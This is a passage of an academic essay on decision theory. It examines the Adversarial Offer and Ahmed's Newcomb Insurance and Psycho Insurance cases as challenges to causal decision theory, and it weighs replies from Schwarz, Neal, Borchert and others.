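The 75% accuracy is convenient but inessential. A follower of CDT will buy one of the two boxes, so a seller who guesses which one at random will be right half the time. Suppose that she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. The box he buys then contains the prize with probability 1/2 − ε. Call the prize X. Two conditions must hold:

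X/2 > 1, so that CDT is certain to value at least one box above its price

(1/2 − ε) · X < 1, so that the seller makes a profit on average

Together they require X to lie between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 75% accuracy, any prize between $2 and $4 works. With 55% accuracy, ε is 0.05 and the upper limit is about $2.22, so the seller could offer a prize of $2.10. CDT values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more and recommends buying it. The box he buys contains the prize only 45% of the time, so it is worth 94.5 cents on average, and he loses an average of 5.5 cents.

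People seem to be at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most rock-paper-scissors players fall into exploitable patterns. One online program that predicts its human opponents' moves had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. Suppose that its owner fixed its throw in advance and offered $1.50 for every human win against $1 for every human loss. Whatever the program's throw, one of the player's three options wins, one loses and one draws, so their CDT values add up to 50 cents. At least one option is therefore worth at least about 17 cents to a follower of CDT, so he plays. At the program's past rate of success, the owner would pay out $150 for every $161 he took in.

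Stuart Armstrong independently described an almost identical game in an online post. The player says "zero", says "one" or leaves. If he names the number the predictor expected, he loses one unit and plays again. If he names the other number, he wins three units and the game ends. Under CDT, one of the numbers always has an expected value of at least 0.5 · 3 − 0.5 · 1 = 1 unit, so a player who follows CDT keeps playing, and keeps losing as long as the predictor guesses correctly. Armstrong concludes that such a player can never learn how well the predictor knows him. This overstates the problem, because the player may know the predictor's record but, under CDT, can't apply it to the number he is about to say.

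### Paying on Monday to avoid Tuesday

Buying a box brings an expected loss but not a certain one, and a causal theorist disputes how the expectation should be calculated. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to any choice on Tuesday. He knows all these rules from the start.

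He could lose nothing by refusing to pay on Monday and refusing to buy on Tuesday, so paying is a certain loss of 20 cents that he could avoid. But a follower of CDT knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. Like the agent outside Spencer's two rooms, he treats his later choice as evidence about what the boxes contain, so he expects to lose 25 cents. Losing 20 cents is better, so according to CDT he should pay.

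He values buying a box at −$0.25 on Monday, but on Tuesday he values the best purchase at $0.50 or more, so he would refuse to pay $0.20 to cancel the sale. Once he has bought a box, he values it at $0.75 and would sell it back for $0.80.

A seller might hope to exploit the buyer's regret more simply, by letting him undo his purchase for a small fee. But if the buyer knows about this offer in advance, he may foresee that he will use it. In that case he won't buy a box, because doing so would only lose him the fee. Offering the extra choice before the sale avoids this problem.

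The fault seems to lie in the buyer's choice on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that someone who followed EDT on Monday, but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay. They also imagine a version in which the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's decision. She pays the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. Nobody would call her foolish for that, any more than they would a gambler who pays a casino to bar him. The money is wasted only because the husband, like the gambler, could have declined to bet.

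### Comparison with Newcomb's problem

A causalist may answer that decisions made at different times need not agree. CDT is already inconsistent over time in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines the agent, CDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing, but afterwards it recommends two-boxing. EDT's advice changes similarly once the agent has looked inside the boxes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these changes are defensible, because in each case something happens between the two decisions. In one case, the agent's commitment can affect what the predictor puts in the box only before the examination. In another, his commitment is evidence about the boxes' contents only before he looks inside. In the Adversarial Offer, by contrast, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday, so the buyer can't influence the contents on Monday or Tuesday, and he learns nothing about them in between.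 His valuation changes only because the purchase is a future choice on Monday and a present one on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think this inconsistency is worse because it produces a sure loss, whereas defenders of other inconsistencies often argue that nobody can build a Dutch book on them.

On Tuesday the buyer can decide what to buy, which he can't do on Monday. A causalist may think this difference should matter, since CDT exists to assess what is under the agent's control. But controlling the purchase gives the buyer no control over the money in the box, so the causalist has to explain why the same box, at the same price, should look at least 75 cents better on Tuesday. The claim that nothing relevant happens overnight therefore seems right. It does assume that an agent's forecast of his own act should bear on the act's value whenever he makes the forecast, and causalists deny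 this.

If the buyer chose a whole policy on Monday, he would not pay, because refusing on both days leaves him 20 cents better off than paying, whatever the seller predicts. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that choosing a policy makes no difference when there is only the original single choice, so he would still lose money in expectation there. They also advise caution about judging a theory by sequences of decisions. They call the single purchase a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, and someone who rejects all tests based on sequences still has to respond to it.

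### Buyers whom nobody can predict

If nobody could predict a follower of CDT, no seller could set up the offer. A causal theorist could then admit that the losses would be embarrassing but deny that anyone will suffer them. This reply requires the buyer to be completely unpredictable, since for any ε above zero the seller can set a prize that makes the offer profitable. Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose that the buyer is a deterministic computer program and that the seller has its source code, so she can run it to see what it will do. A causal theorist who insists on unpredictability must therefore say that no such program can follow CDT, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find this answer unsatisfactory.

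Neal leaves open whether anyone could set up the Adversarial Offer. He suspects that following CDT itself makes a person unpredictable. He argues this for another unstable problem, but the argument might apply here as follows. The buyer has a button that switches his provisional choice between B1 and B2, and his choice becomes final when a hidden timer runs out. While B1 is showing, he grows more confident that the seller expected B1, so he presses the button. Once B2 is showing, he soon has reason to press it again. His final choice depends on split-second timing, which a stray thought or an uncomfortable chair could alter. For such a buyer, following CDT amounts to randomising, so a rule against randomising in effect forbids following CDT. Neal thinks that a predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts in detail to reach even 80% accuracy.

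This might protect a buyer who keeps switching until the end. But the seller doesn't need 80% accuracy. If she is right 51% of the time, a prize of $2.02 earns her a small profit, and tired people pressing buttons may well have habits that make them that predictable. Many followers of CDT wouldn't vacillate at all. If a buyer takes Armendt's shortcut and just picks a box, the seller can profit from whatever habit guides his pick.

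A causalist might also call the case irrelevant because CDT wasn't designed for dealing with sellers who predict their customers' choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer offer little argument against this, but they think few decision theorists will like it. Newcomb's problem also involves a predictor, and causalists have long held that their theory gets it right.

### Tossing a coin, and the seller's answer

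Suppose instead that the buyer has a coin, and the seller can't predict how it will land. If the buyer flips it to choose a box, the box he buys contains $3 at least half the time, so he gains at least 50 cents on average. He would do better than the follower of EDT, who buys neither box.

CDT doesn't require the buyer to toss a coin, though, because a free toss can at best tie with the boxes, as it did with the two cities in Death in Damascus. A follower of CDT may break every tie by taking the first box in alphabetical order, and the seller can predict him as easily as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the seller could put an extra cent in B1, and the buyer might then no longer be indifferent between the boxes.

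If the buyer tosses a coin whenever the boxes tie, the seller might put nothing in either box when she expects him to randomise. She can't predict how the coin will land, but whether he will toss it may be as predictable as any other decision. This version doesn't reliably exploit him, because the original argument relied on there being money in at least one box. He may now believe that she probably expected him to randomise and that both boxes are probably empty, in which case under CDT he should keep his dollar.

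Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch the buyer. She fills the boxes according to her forecast of which one he will end up buying, if any. If she sees him choose a box at random, she takes the money out. She might see him toss a coin or, with more advanced equipment, detect from his brain activity that he is silently reciting a counting rhyme. Randomising now causes the boxes to be empty, so under CDT its value is about −$1 multiplied by the chance that he buys something. That is worse than walking away, so a buyer who follows CDT won't randomise. The original argument then applies, and he buys a box without randomising and loses money on average.

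In another version, the seller doesn't need to watch the buyer. She leaves both boxes empty if she expects him to randomise, but makes the prize larger the more he suspects that she has done so. If he thinks it 80% likely that both boxes are empty, the probabilities of money in the two boxes still add up to at least 0.2, so he thinks at least one box has at least a 10% chance of containing the prize. A prize of $12 makes that box worth at least $1.20 to him. This scheme requires a better predictor than the original, because the seller profits only if the box he buys contains the $12 less than one time in twelve.

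Neal regards bans on randomising as unmotivated. In Nozick's original paper, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, and Neal compares this to leaving it empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. People often randomise in games, so a theory of choice should allow for it. This objection is somewhat persuasive in Newcomb's problem, where the rule takes away a chance at the million. It is less persuasive here, because the buyer knows the rule and can avoid the penalty at no cost by keeping his dollar. The seller penalises anyone who randomises, including a follower of EDT who tosses a coin.

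### Staying undecided

If the buyer may choose only a ratifiable option, he can't choose any of buying B1, buying B2 or buying neither. When he is sure he will buy one box, he prefers the other, and when he is sure he will buy neither, he would rather buy either of them. Tossing an unpredictable fair coin to pick a box would be ratifiable, but the seller can change that by leaving both boxes empty when she expects him to toss it. Once he is sure he will toss the coin, he thinks the boxes are probably empty and would rather keep his dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the defence that he should be able to randomise without her foreseeing even that he will. They reply that someone who insists on this might as well declare all Newcomb-like problems impossible or irrelevant.

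Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, draws a different conclusion from the lack of a ratifiable option. On his preferred form of CDT, an option must have the highest expected value at the moment the agent chooses it. Buying a box fails this test, because by then the buyer expects that box to be empty, and walking away fails it too. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than a follower of EDT and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

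This part of the reply depends entirely on the seller being unable to foresee this. With her stipulated 75% accuracy, she foresees the purchase three times out of four, whether the buyer decided firmly or drifted into it at the deadline. This part of the reply therefore changes the case, much as the appeal to unpredictability did.

Schwarz also considers a seller who can foresee how the indecision will end, and finds that the buyer then has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. If the buyer is evenly undecided between the boxes, he expects to end up with one that she probably left empty, so remaining undecided is worth −$0.25. But each box has a 56% chance of containing $3, and under CDT buying it is worth about 69 cents. So the buyer has a reason to choose one, and as soon as he does, the other looks better. Skyrms would have let him stay undecided where the two boxes tie,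 but Schwarz also takes into account the value of being undecided, which is lower than the value of buying either box.

In that situation Schwarz finds it intuitively better not to buy. If that is right, the buyer can refuse on both days. Schwarz also allows that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the three options. In that case, a buyer who expects to buy a box on Tuesday anyway should pay the 20 cents on Monday. Schwarz doesn't find this very troubling, because CDT never permitted the purchase that the buyer is paying to avoid.

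Schwarz has a good point about who is responsible for the loss. If CDT doesn't permit buying a box, a person who buys one isn't following CDT, and the sure loss on Monday comes from anticipating an irrational act. The problem with this defence is that CDT doesn't permit walking away either. The buyer must take one of the two boxes or walk away, and walking away keeps his dollar safe at no cost. Schwarz's intuition that he should walk away can't come from comparing CDT values, because the argument about the two probabilities shows that some box always looks better than nothing, whatever the buyer believes at the moment of choice. CDT would need an additional principle to recommend walking away, and Schwarz doesn't supply one.

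### A different account of causation

CDT's advice also depends on what counts as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* distinguishes two versions of the theory. Temporal CDT treats causation as physical processes ordered in time, while structural CDT uses structural causal models, which represent a system as a graph whose arrows show how variation in one quantity constrains another. In the paper's bandit problem, where an agent chooses among options with uncertain rewards, an adversary tricks an agent following temporal CDT into choosing poorly. The paper proposes an axiom for deciding which way the arrows point, and claims that the resulting structural CDT avoids the trap and does better in several standard decision problems.

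The trap is a different problem from the Adversarial Offer, but suppose we make a similar move in the Offer and draw an arrow from the buyer's choice to the seller's forecast. The probability of money in B1 may then vary with whether he buys it, in which case CDT values the purchase at −$0.25 and recommends that he walk away. But the same reasoning would seem to justify an arrow from the choice to the forecast in Newcomb's problem, where CDT would then recommend one-boxing. A causalist who wants to keep two-boxing needs a reason to draw the arrow only in the Adversarial Offer. Both forecasts are made before the choice and are evidence for it in the same way, so it is hard to see what that reason could be.

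### Caution about risk and about probabilities

A more conservative repair keeps the causal picture but makes the buyer averse to risk, as Solomon does with the agent when defending CDT against the Frustrater. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so this defence doesn't apply to their case as stated, but it is worth trying. If the buyer is equally inclined to buy either box and not at all inclined to walk away, each box has a 56.25% chance of containing $3. With the same risk function as before, r(x) = x², buying either box has a risk-weighted value of 3 · 0.5625² − 1, or about −5 cents, so he prefers to walk away.

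As he becomes more inclined to walk away, however, he becomes more confident that both boxes are full. If he is sure he will walk away, each box has a risk-weighted value of about $1.30 after subtracting its price. His deliberation settles on a probability of only about 5% for walking away, compared with about 85% for taking the Frustrater's envelope. Ordinary risk aversion offers much less protection here than against the Frustrater, because the seller fills both boxes for people she expects to refuse them.

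Oesterheld and Conitzer think imprecise probabilities are more promising. The buyer knows how often the seller is right, but until he knows what he will do, he can't infer from this which box she expected him to buy. He might therefore consider several probability distributions without settling on one. Suppose one gives a 75% chance that she expected B1, and another gives a 75% chance that she expected B2. He then assesses each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Buying B1 has an expected value of −$0.25 under the first distribution, and buying B2 has the same expected value under the second. Walking away is worth $0 under both, so he walks away. He can foresee this on Monday, so he doesn't pay the 20 cents.

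The same rule recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Whatever probability he assigns to the million being there, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, so its worst case is also $1,000 better. He can therefore keep the central commitment of CDT and still refuse the boxes in the Adversarial Offer.

The causalist has to give up a principle about complementary bets, which are pairs of bets where one wins exactly when the other loses. The principle is that an agent with precise probabilities who can bet on or against an event at fair odds should always be willing to take at least one side. The causalist buys because B1 and B2 are roughly complementary for him, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Seamus Bradley argues that people with imprecise probabilities may refuse both sides and that this helps them avoid Dutch books, although he has a very different kind of Dutch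 book in mind.

Borchert's *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision* (2023) gives a reason to think the buyer's probabilities should be imprecise. Decision theorists often take an agent's probabilities as given and ask only what the agent should do with them. Borchert objects that they must also ask which probabilities the agent's evidence supports. His main example is the Frustrater, an alleged counterexample to CDT that he argues fails if evidence can be unspecific. He thinks the same considerations apply to the Adversarial Offer. This makes the reply less ad hoc, since the buyer doesn't adopt imprecise probabilities merely to avoid losing money.

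But his evidence becomes more specific as he makes up his mind. Once he is sure that he will walk away, he can infer from the seller's record a 75% chance that she predicted this and filled both boxes. Every distribution he can still reasonably consider then gives each box at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so a box is worth at least $2.25 and he should buy one under the worst-case rule. To keep refusing, he must either ignore what he knows about his own decision or decide before he takes it into account. The worst-case rule gives the right answer at the start of deliberation, which orthodox CDT never does, but it doesn't make walking away ratifiable.

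Recent work on a related worst-case rule doesn't remove this difficulty. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes simple learning programs that follow infra-Bayesianism, which separates uncertainty that an agent can express as a probability from uncertainty that gives it no basis for one. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value. The experiments include a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, but not the Adversarial Offer.

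Aryal and colleagues' agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. EDT switches to one-boxing at the same threshold with these prizes, since 10a exceeds 1 + 10(1 − a) when the accuracy a is above 0.55. The worst-case rule plays no part in this result, because they give the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it has no uncertainty to be cautious about. It one-boxes because its model makes the prediction depend on the policy it adopts. If the Adversarial Offer were modelled in the same way, a policy of always buying B1 would be worth −$0.25, and the agent would reject it for much the same reason as a follower of EDT. The paper therefore doesn't support a causalist who wants to refuse the boxes and still two-box.

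It does give some idea of how much an agent can lose by being cautious in general. In another experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in risky worlds the one that usually gives the higher reward occasionally brings a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured each agent's regret, meaning how far it fell short of the best policy for an agent that knew which world it was in. In mostly risky worlds, the cautious agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with 609.6 for an ordinary Bayesian agent that wrongly started out 99% confident of safety. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate starting beliefs. These are toy simulations, but they suggest that a causalist who adopts a worst-case rule everywhere to save a quarter of a dollar on a box could lose a good deal more in decisions where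 nobody is trying to exploit him.

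## Newcomb Insurance: two choices judged together or one at a time

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays on Monday only because he expects to make a bad purchase on Tuesday, so a causalist who can persuade him not to buy on Tuesday has solved both problems. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), a defence of EDT, contains a two-stage problem in which neither choice looks bad by itself. Ahmed uses it against the causalists' favourite argument for two-boxing, that a one-boxer could have had $1,000 more whatever the predictor did.

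In this problem, which he calls Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to one-box and nothing if she expected you to two-box. After you take one box or both, but before anyone opens the opaque box, you must bet on whether she foresaw how many boxes you took. If you bet that she was right, you win $25 if she was and lose $75 if she wasn't. If you bet that she was wrong, you win $75 if she was and lose $25 if she wasn't. You know all this from the start, and she makes no forecast about the bet. There are four possible plans:

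| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The name comes from the two plans in the middle, which pay the same amount whatever she expected.

### One choice at a time

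It is easiest to start with the bet, because when you choose your boxes you can foresee how you will bet. Decision theorists call this way of reasoning "sophisticated". The "myopic" alternative is to pick the plan that looks best now and take its first step, without asking whether you will carry out the rest. Schwarz remarks in a blog post on Ahmed's case, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, that almost everyone finds the sophisticated approach more reasonable.

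By the time you bet, you have already chosen your boxes, and CDT treats that choice like any other evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is 90% reliable, betting that she was right is worth 0.9 · 25 − 0.1 · 75, or $15, and betting that she was wrong is worth −$15. Betting that she was right is better whenever her reliability exceeds 75%. EDT agrees, because your bet gives you no further evidence about what she predicted.

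Now go back to the boxes, and let p be your probability that she expected you to one-box. Since you know that you will bet on her being right, the CDT values are:

U(one-box) = 125p − 75(1 − p) = 200p − 75

U(two-box) = 25p + 25(1 − p) = 25

One-boxing is better if p is above 1/2, and two-boxing is better if p is below it. The decision is self-reinforcing, because being sure that you will choose an option makes that option better. If you are sure that you will one-box, p is 0.9 and one-boxing is worth $105, but if you are sure that you will two-box, p is 0.1 and one-boxing is worth −$55. A follower of CDT may therefore take one box or two, depending on what he initially expects to do, but he always bets that the predictor was right.

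One plan dominates another if it pays more whichever forecast she made. If you one-box and bet that she was right, you get $125 or −$75, which is $50 less in either case than you would have got by two-boxing and betting that she was wrong. If you two-box and bet that she was right, you get $25 either way, but one-boxing and betting that she was wrong would have got you $75. So whichever boxes the follower of CDT takes, he carries out a dominated plan. If he had compared the CDT values of all four plans in advance, he would never have picked a dominated one.

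A follower of EDT also carries out a dominated plan. With a 90% reliable predictor, EDT values one-boxing and betting that the predictor was right at $105, and the other three plans at $75, $25 and −$5 in the order of the table. He makes the same two choices whether he considers them together or separately. He doesn't mind that his plan is dominated, because he thinks dominance matters only when the choice is not evidence about the states. As Neal points out, Ahmed admits that one can say "you could have done better" to followers of both theories. Ahmed wants to stop causalists from using the remark against one-boxers.

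### The Could-Have-Done-Better principle

Ahmed thinks the causalists' argument relies on a general principle he calls Could-Have-Done-Better, which forbids an option if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem violates it, because you know that two-boxing would get you $1,000 more. Walking away from the Adversarial Offer without knowing which box is full doesn't violate it, because you can't identify the better alternative.

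The sequential version of the principle forbids a sequence of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative sequence would leave you better off. Followers of CDT violate it in Newcomb Insurance. They could reject the sequential version, but Ahmed argues that whatever motivates the principle for single acts also motivates it for sequences. If they reject one version, Ahmed says, the other is "completely unmotivated", and so is the complaint that one-boxers throw away $1,000.

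This has some appeal, since losing $50 over two choices is as bad as losing $50 in one. But a causalist can accept that and still ask whether the person could have gained the $50 at any point.

### What the agent controls

Schwarz replies that there was no such moment. He thinks the principle for single acts is attractive because you should make the most of your situation, and someone who passes up a better option hasn't done so. But when you choose your boxes, you don't control how you will bet, and when you bet, you no longer control which boxes you took. Weirich (2015), in a review also titled *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, similarly replies that an agent directly controls the options in front of him but only indirectly controls a sequence, so we should judge the sequence by judging each choice in it.

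Schwarz compares your earlier and later selves to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Regretting that your partner betrayed you doesn't show that you chose badly. The comparison is weakened by Schwarz's own claim, in a later post, that agents who all care only about the same total can't fall into this kind of trap, since your two selves do care about the same total.

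A better comparison is a coordination problem. Two friends want to spend the evening together and would both rather go to the cinema, but each goes to the pub because he expects to find the other there. They have the same goal, and neither could do better by changing only his own choice, but both would be better off if both changed. Newcomb Insurance works in the same way. Suppose the $100 is in the box, and you one-box and bet that the predictor was right. You get $125. Changing only the number of boxes would have given you $25 and changing only the bet would have given you $75, but changing both would have given you $175. If the box is empty and you two-box and make the same bet, you get $25. Changing one choice would have given you −$75 or −$25, but changing both would have given you $75.

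So the sequential principle can fail even when nobody's interests conflict, and the causalist has a reason to reject it that doesn't apply to the principle for single acts. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer can get the extra $1,000 by changing only one choice, which he can do now.

### Choosing a whole plan

The friends could have avoided the pub by talking beforehand. Your earlier self can't talk things over with your later self, but he can make plans, so why doesn't he plan on the better pair of choices? If you could settle both choices at once, it seems that CDT would recommend betting that the predictor was wrong, since both plans that include betting she was right are dominated. But when the time comes to bet, CDT recommends betting that she was right.

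This looks like a failure of dynamic consistency, since you couldn't rationally carry out the plan you would rationally adopt. Schwarz thinks we should expect such failures if your desires change along the way, or if your beliefs change in a way that breaks the standard rule for updating on evidence. Neither happens here. You know you will choose rationally at each stage, and between the two choices you learn nothing you hadn't foreseen. It seems odd that CDT's advice depends on whether we describe this as one decision or two.

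To find out what CDT really advises, Schwarz looks for equilibria of deliberation, like the one in Death in Damascus. The answer depends on what the predictor can foresee if you never make up your mind and simply end up taking one box or two. She may foresee only that you will be undecided and have to guess the rest, or she may foresee how the indecision will end. Schwarz treats her as practically infallible otherwise, which gives these equilibria:

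| | She can only guess how indecision ends | She foresees how indecision ends |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a whole plan | Undecided about the boxes, set on betting that she was wrong: $75 | Undecided about the boxes, set on betting that she was right: $75 |
| Choosing boxes, with the bet to come | One-box: $125; two-box: $25; undecided: $75 | One-box: $125; two-box: $25; undecided: $75 |

With the predictor who guesses, suppose you judge both choices together. If you plan to two-box and bet that she was wrong, you become confident that she expected two-boxing, so one-boxing with the same bet looks better. If you switch to that plan, you become confident that she expected one-boxing, and two-boxing looks better again. The only stable state is to be evenly undecided between the two plans. Your bet against her guess then wins half the time, and the average payoff is $75. If you judge the choices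 one at a time, the same indecision is stable, but you may also settle on one-boxing or two-boxing and then bet that she was right.

If the predictor foresees how your indecision ends, being undecided between the two plans that bet against her is worth only $25, because you lose the bet every time. Schwarz finds that you should instead be undecided between the two dominated plans, which is worth $75 because you win the bet whatever you end up doing. No plan looks better than that when you think both forecasts equally likely. This result depends on how we value indecision. Schwarz takes into account that the predictor's forecast will match whatever you end up doing. Skyrms would value the same state at $25, the average of the two plans' CDT values, and would shift towards betting that she was wrong.

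Schwarz favours a form of CDT that recommends the best equilibrium when there are several. It recommends that you one-box and bet that the predictor was right, for $125. He accepts that this violates the sequential principle. It doesn't yet give us a plan that is rational to adopt but irrational to carry out, because no plan is rational to adopt. The only rational attitude to the four plans is indecision. Schwarz calls this a lucky coincidence.

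### The variant with a coin

This lucky result no longer holds if you can toss a fair coin to decide how many boxes to take, as Schwarz supposes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. The predictor foresees that you will toss the coin but not how it will land. If you toss it and bet that she was wrong, your average payoff is $125 if the opaque box is full and $25 if it is empty. The box is equally likely to be full or empty, so this plan is worth $75, and it is the only plan that CDT allows.

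If you make the two choices separately, Schwarz's form of CDT still recommends one-boxing and then betting that the predictor was right. Dynamic consistency therefore fails in both directions, because it is irrational to carry out the plan that is rational to adopt, and also irrational to adopt the one that is rational to carry out.

But the person who chooses one step at a time ends up with $125, while the person who can choose a whole plan averages $75. Schwarz explains that the difference comes from what the predictor gives them. You can rationally intend to one-box only if you don't also control the bet, and the predictor puts $100 in the box if you intend to one-box. Someone who controls both choices will toss the coin, so the predictor fills his box only half the time. Tossing the coin and betting against the predictor pays as much as the other plan if the box is full and $100 more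 if it is empty, so he does worse only because his box is full less often. Schwarz says that when we feel a good plan ought to be good to carry out, we aren't imagining that being able to plan leaves us poorer.

He adds that you shouldn't bind your later choice when you choose your boxes, even if you could. CDT seems unable to give this advice. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and a causalist shouldn't turn down an option merely because taking it would be evidence that the box is empty. Suppose you are sure that you will one-box without binding yourself. You then believe that the $100 is in the box, so binding yourself to two-box and bet against her looks worth $175 instead of $125. Followers of CDT would therefore want to bind themselves, and the predictor would foresee this.

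Causalists could avoid part of the problem by being less demanding. Permissive CDT, as Schwarz calls it, allows any ratifiable option, however poor it is compared with the others. It allows you to toss the coin and then bet that she was wrong, so you can carry out the plan that you could rationally adopt. Schwarz proves that this holds in general, except in some unusual cases where you can't tell what you would do later. But permissive CDT also allows you to one-box and bet that she was right, which it wouldn't allow as a plan, so the other half of dynamic consistency still fails.

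Picking the best equilibrium can also make you abandon a good plan halfway through. In Schwarz's example, you decide whether to press one button, and then whether to press a second. If the predictor expected you to press only the first, you get $15 for pressing neither and $12 for doing anything else. If she expected anything else, you get $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. The only ratifiable plan is to press both. You can't settle on pressing only the first, because you would then expect $12 when pressing neither would pay $15. But once you have pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible. Leaving the second button alone is now ratifiable and brings $12, so under the best-equilibrium theory you should do that.

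### A version with a sure loss

In Newcomb Insurance nobody is certain to lose money, and people who one-box and bet on a good predictor do well. Ahmed has a companion case, Psycho Insurance, that he thinks amounts to a Dutch book. You can press a button, which costs you $1 if the predictor expected you to press it and earns you $1 if she didn't. You can then bet that she was right, winning 50 cents if she was and losing $1.50 if she wasn't. Since you trust her, you will take the bet.

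If you press the button and take the bet, you lose 50 cents whatever she expected. If you leave the button alone and take the bet, you win 50 cents if she foresaw that and lose $1.50 if she didn't. CDT recommends pressing if you think it more likely than not that she expected you to press, so you accept a guaranteed loss that you could have avoided by leaving the button alone and refusing the bet.

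Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, gives two replies. One is that you shouldn't stick with your initial probabilities. Leaving the button alone is the best equilibrium, worth 50 cents, and once you settle on it, you will be confident that the predictor expected it. On his form of CDT, you never incur the sure loss.

Schwarz's other reply is for causalists who allow any equilibrium. He doubts that pressing the button is one. Suppose you are sure that you will press it and that she predicted this, and you ask what would happen if you didn't. You might still believe that she had expected you to press. You would then think her prediction was wrong and refuse the bet, leaving you with $0, which is better than losing 50 cents. Schwarz compares this to a convinced two-boxer who imagines taking only the opaque box, and who may well imagine doing so knowing that it is empty.

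This reply is ingenious, but it would undermine Schwarz's own solution to Newcomb Insurance. There he assumes that if you had taken the other number of boxes, you would still have bet that the predictor was right. Suppose instead that you would have kept your belief about her forecast. Then if you are about to one-box, you think that two-boxing would lead you to bet against her and get $175 instead of $125. If you are about to two-box, you think that one-boxing would lead you to bet against her and get $75 instead of $25. So neither choice is ratifiable. A causalist who uses the reply to escape the sure loss can't also recommend the $125.

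Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, traces these problems to a feature that all the versions share. While you are choosing, CDT ignores what an option indicates about anything the option doesn't affect, but once you have chosen it, CDT uses that same information in your next decision. Ahmed concludes that it is a mistake to think agents have a special perspective on their own acts from which connections visible to everyone else don't count. Causalists would say that the perspective is special only because you can't bring something about merely by finding evidence for it.

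### Whether anyone could stage the problem

Neal has a different objection to Newcomb Insurance. He thinks that setting it up, unlike setting up Newcomb's problem, would take fantastic technology. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor could sort people into categories and look up how often each category one-boxes. This might work well enough, because the case for two-boxing doesn't weaken as you become more inclined to two-box, and few people would waver for long.

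But if you compare whole plans in Newcomb Insurance, two are dominated and two remain. One-boxing and betting that the predictor was wrong is worth $75, and two-boxing with the same bet is worth 200p − 25 dollars. The two plans tie when p is 1/2, and leaning toward either one makes the other look better. Neal devised his story about the button and the hidden timer for this case, and he concludes that your final choice is effectively random.

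If your choice is random, it is independent of the forecast. Let p be the probability that the predictor forecasts one-boxing and q the probability that you one-box. She is right with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is 1/2 for any q if p is 1/2. You would bet on her only if you thought her more than 75% reliable, so the problem as Ahmed describes it can't arise. Putting $50 or less in the transparent box doesn't help, and putting in more than $50 removes one of the two cases of domination.

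He also questions Ahmed's remark that the predictor "neither knows nor cares" about the bet. If the predictor relies on records of how people chose, those people must have known that a bet was coming, because the bet would have changed some of their choices.

Neal's argument is sound for people who vacillate, but Ahmed's objection concerns followers of CDT who foresee how they will bet. For them the choice of boxes is self-reinforcing, and they have no reason to keep pressing the button. Neal grants that their reasoning seems stable, though he doubts that a thoughtful person would choose on a first impression. If some people do, a predictor might learn which kinds of people start out inclined to one-box.

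She might not need 75% accuracy either, since, as Neal notes, one can change the payoffs. Suppose the bet that she was right wins $45 or loses $55, and the opposite bet wins $55 or loses $45. Betting that she was right then makes sense if she is right more than 55% of the time, and each dominated plan still pays $10 less than the plan that dominates it. People who vacillate would still be unpredictable, but they could avoid the dominated plans by betting against her.

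In the fantastic version, the predictor simulates you so well that the simulation is conscious and has the same experiences as you, so you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one. Neal assumes that you think both equally likely and that you care about the real participant's money either way. Since you might be the simulation, your choice might cause the forecast, and CDT has to take that into account.

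Suppose you are confident that your counterpart will one-box and bet that the predictor was right. If you do the same, the payoff is $125. If you two-box and bet that she was wrong, the payoff is $175 if you are real. If you are the simulation, your choice makes her expect two-boxing, but your counterpart one-boxes and bets that she was right, so the payoff is −$75. The average is $50. One-boxing and betting that she was right is therefore no longer dominated, and Neal finds that it is the only ratifiable plan. A randomised choice between plans can also be in equilibrium, but it is worth only $87.50. CDT and EDT agree on the $125 plan, and you have no reason to abandon it when you come to bet.

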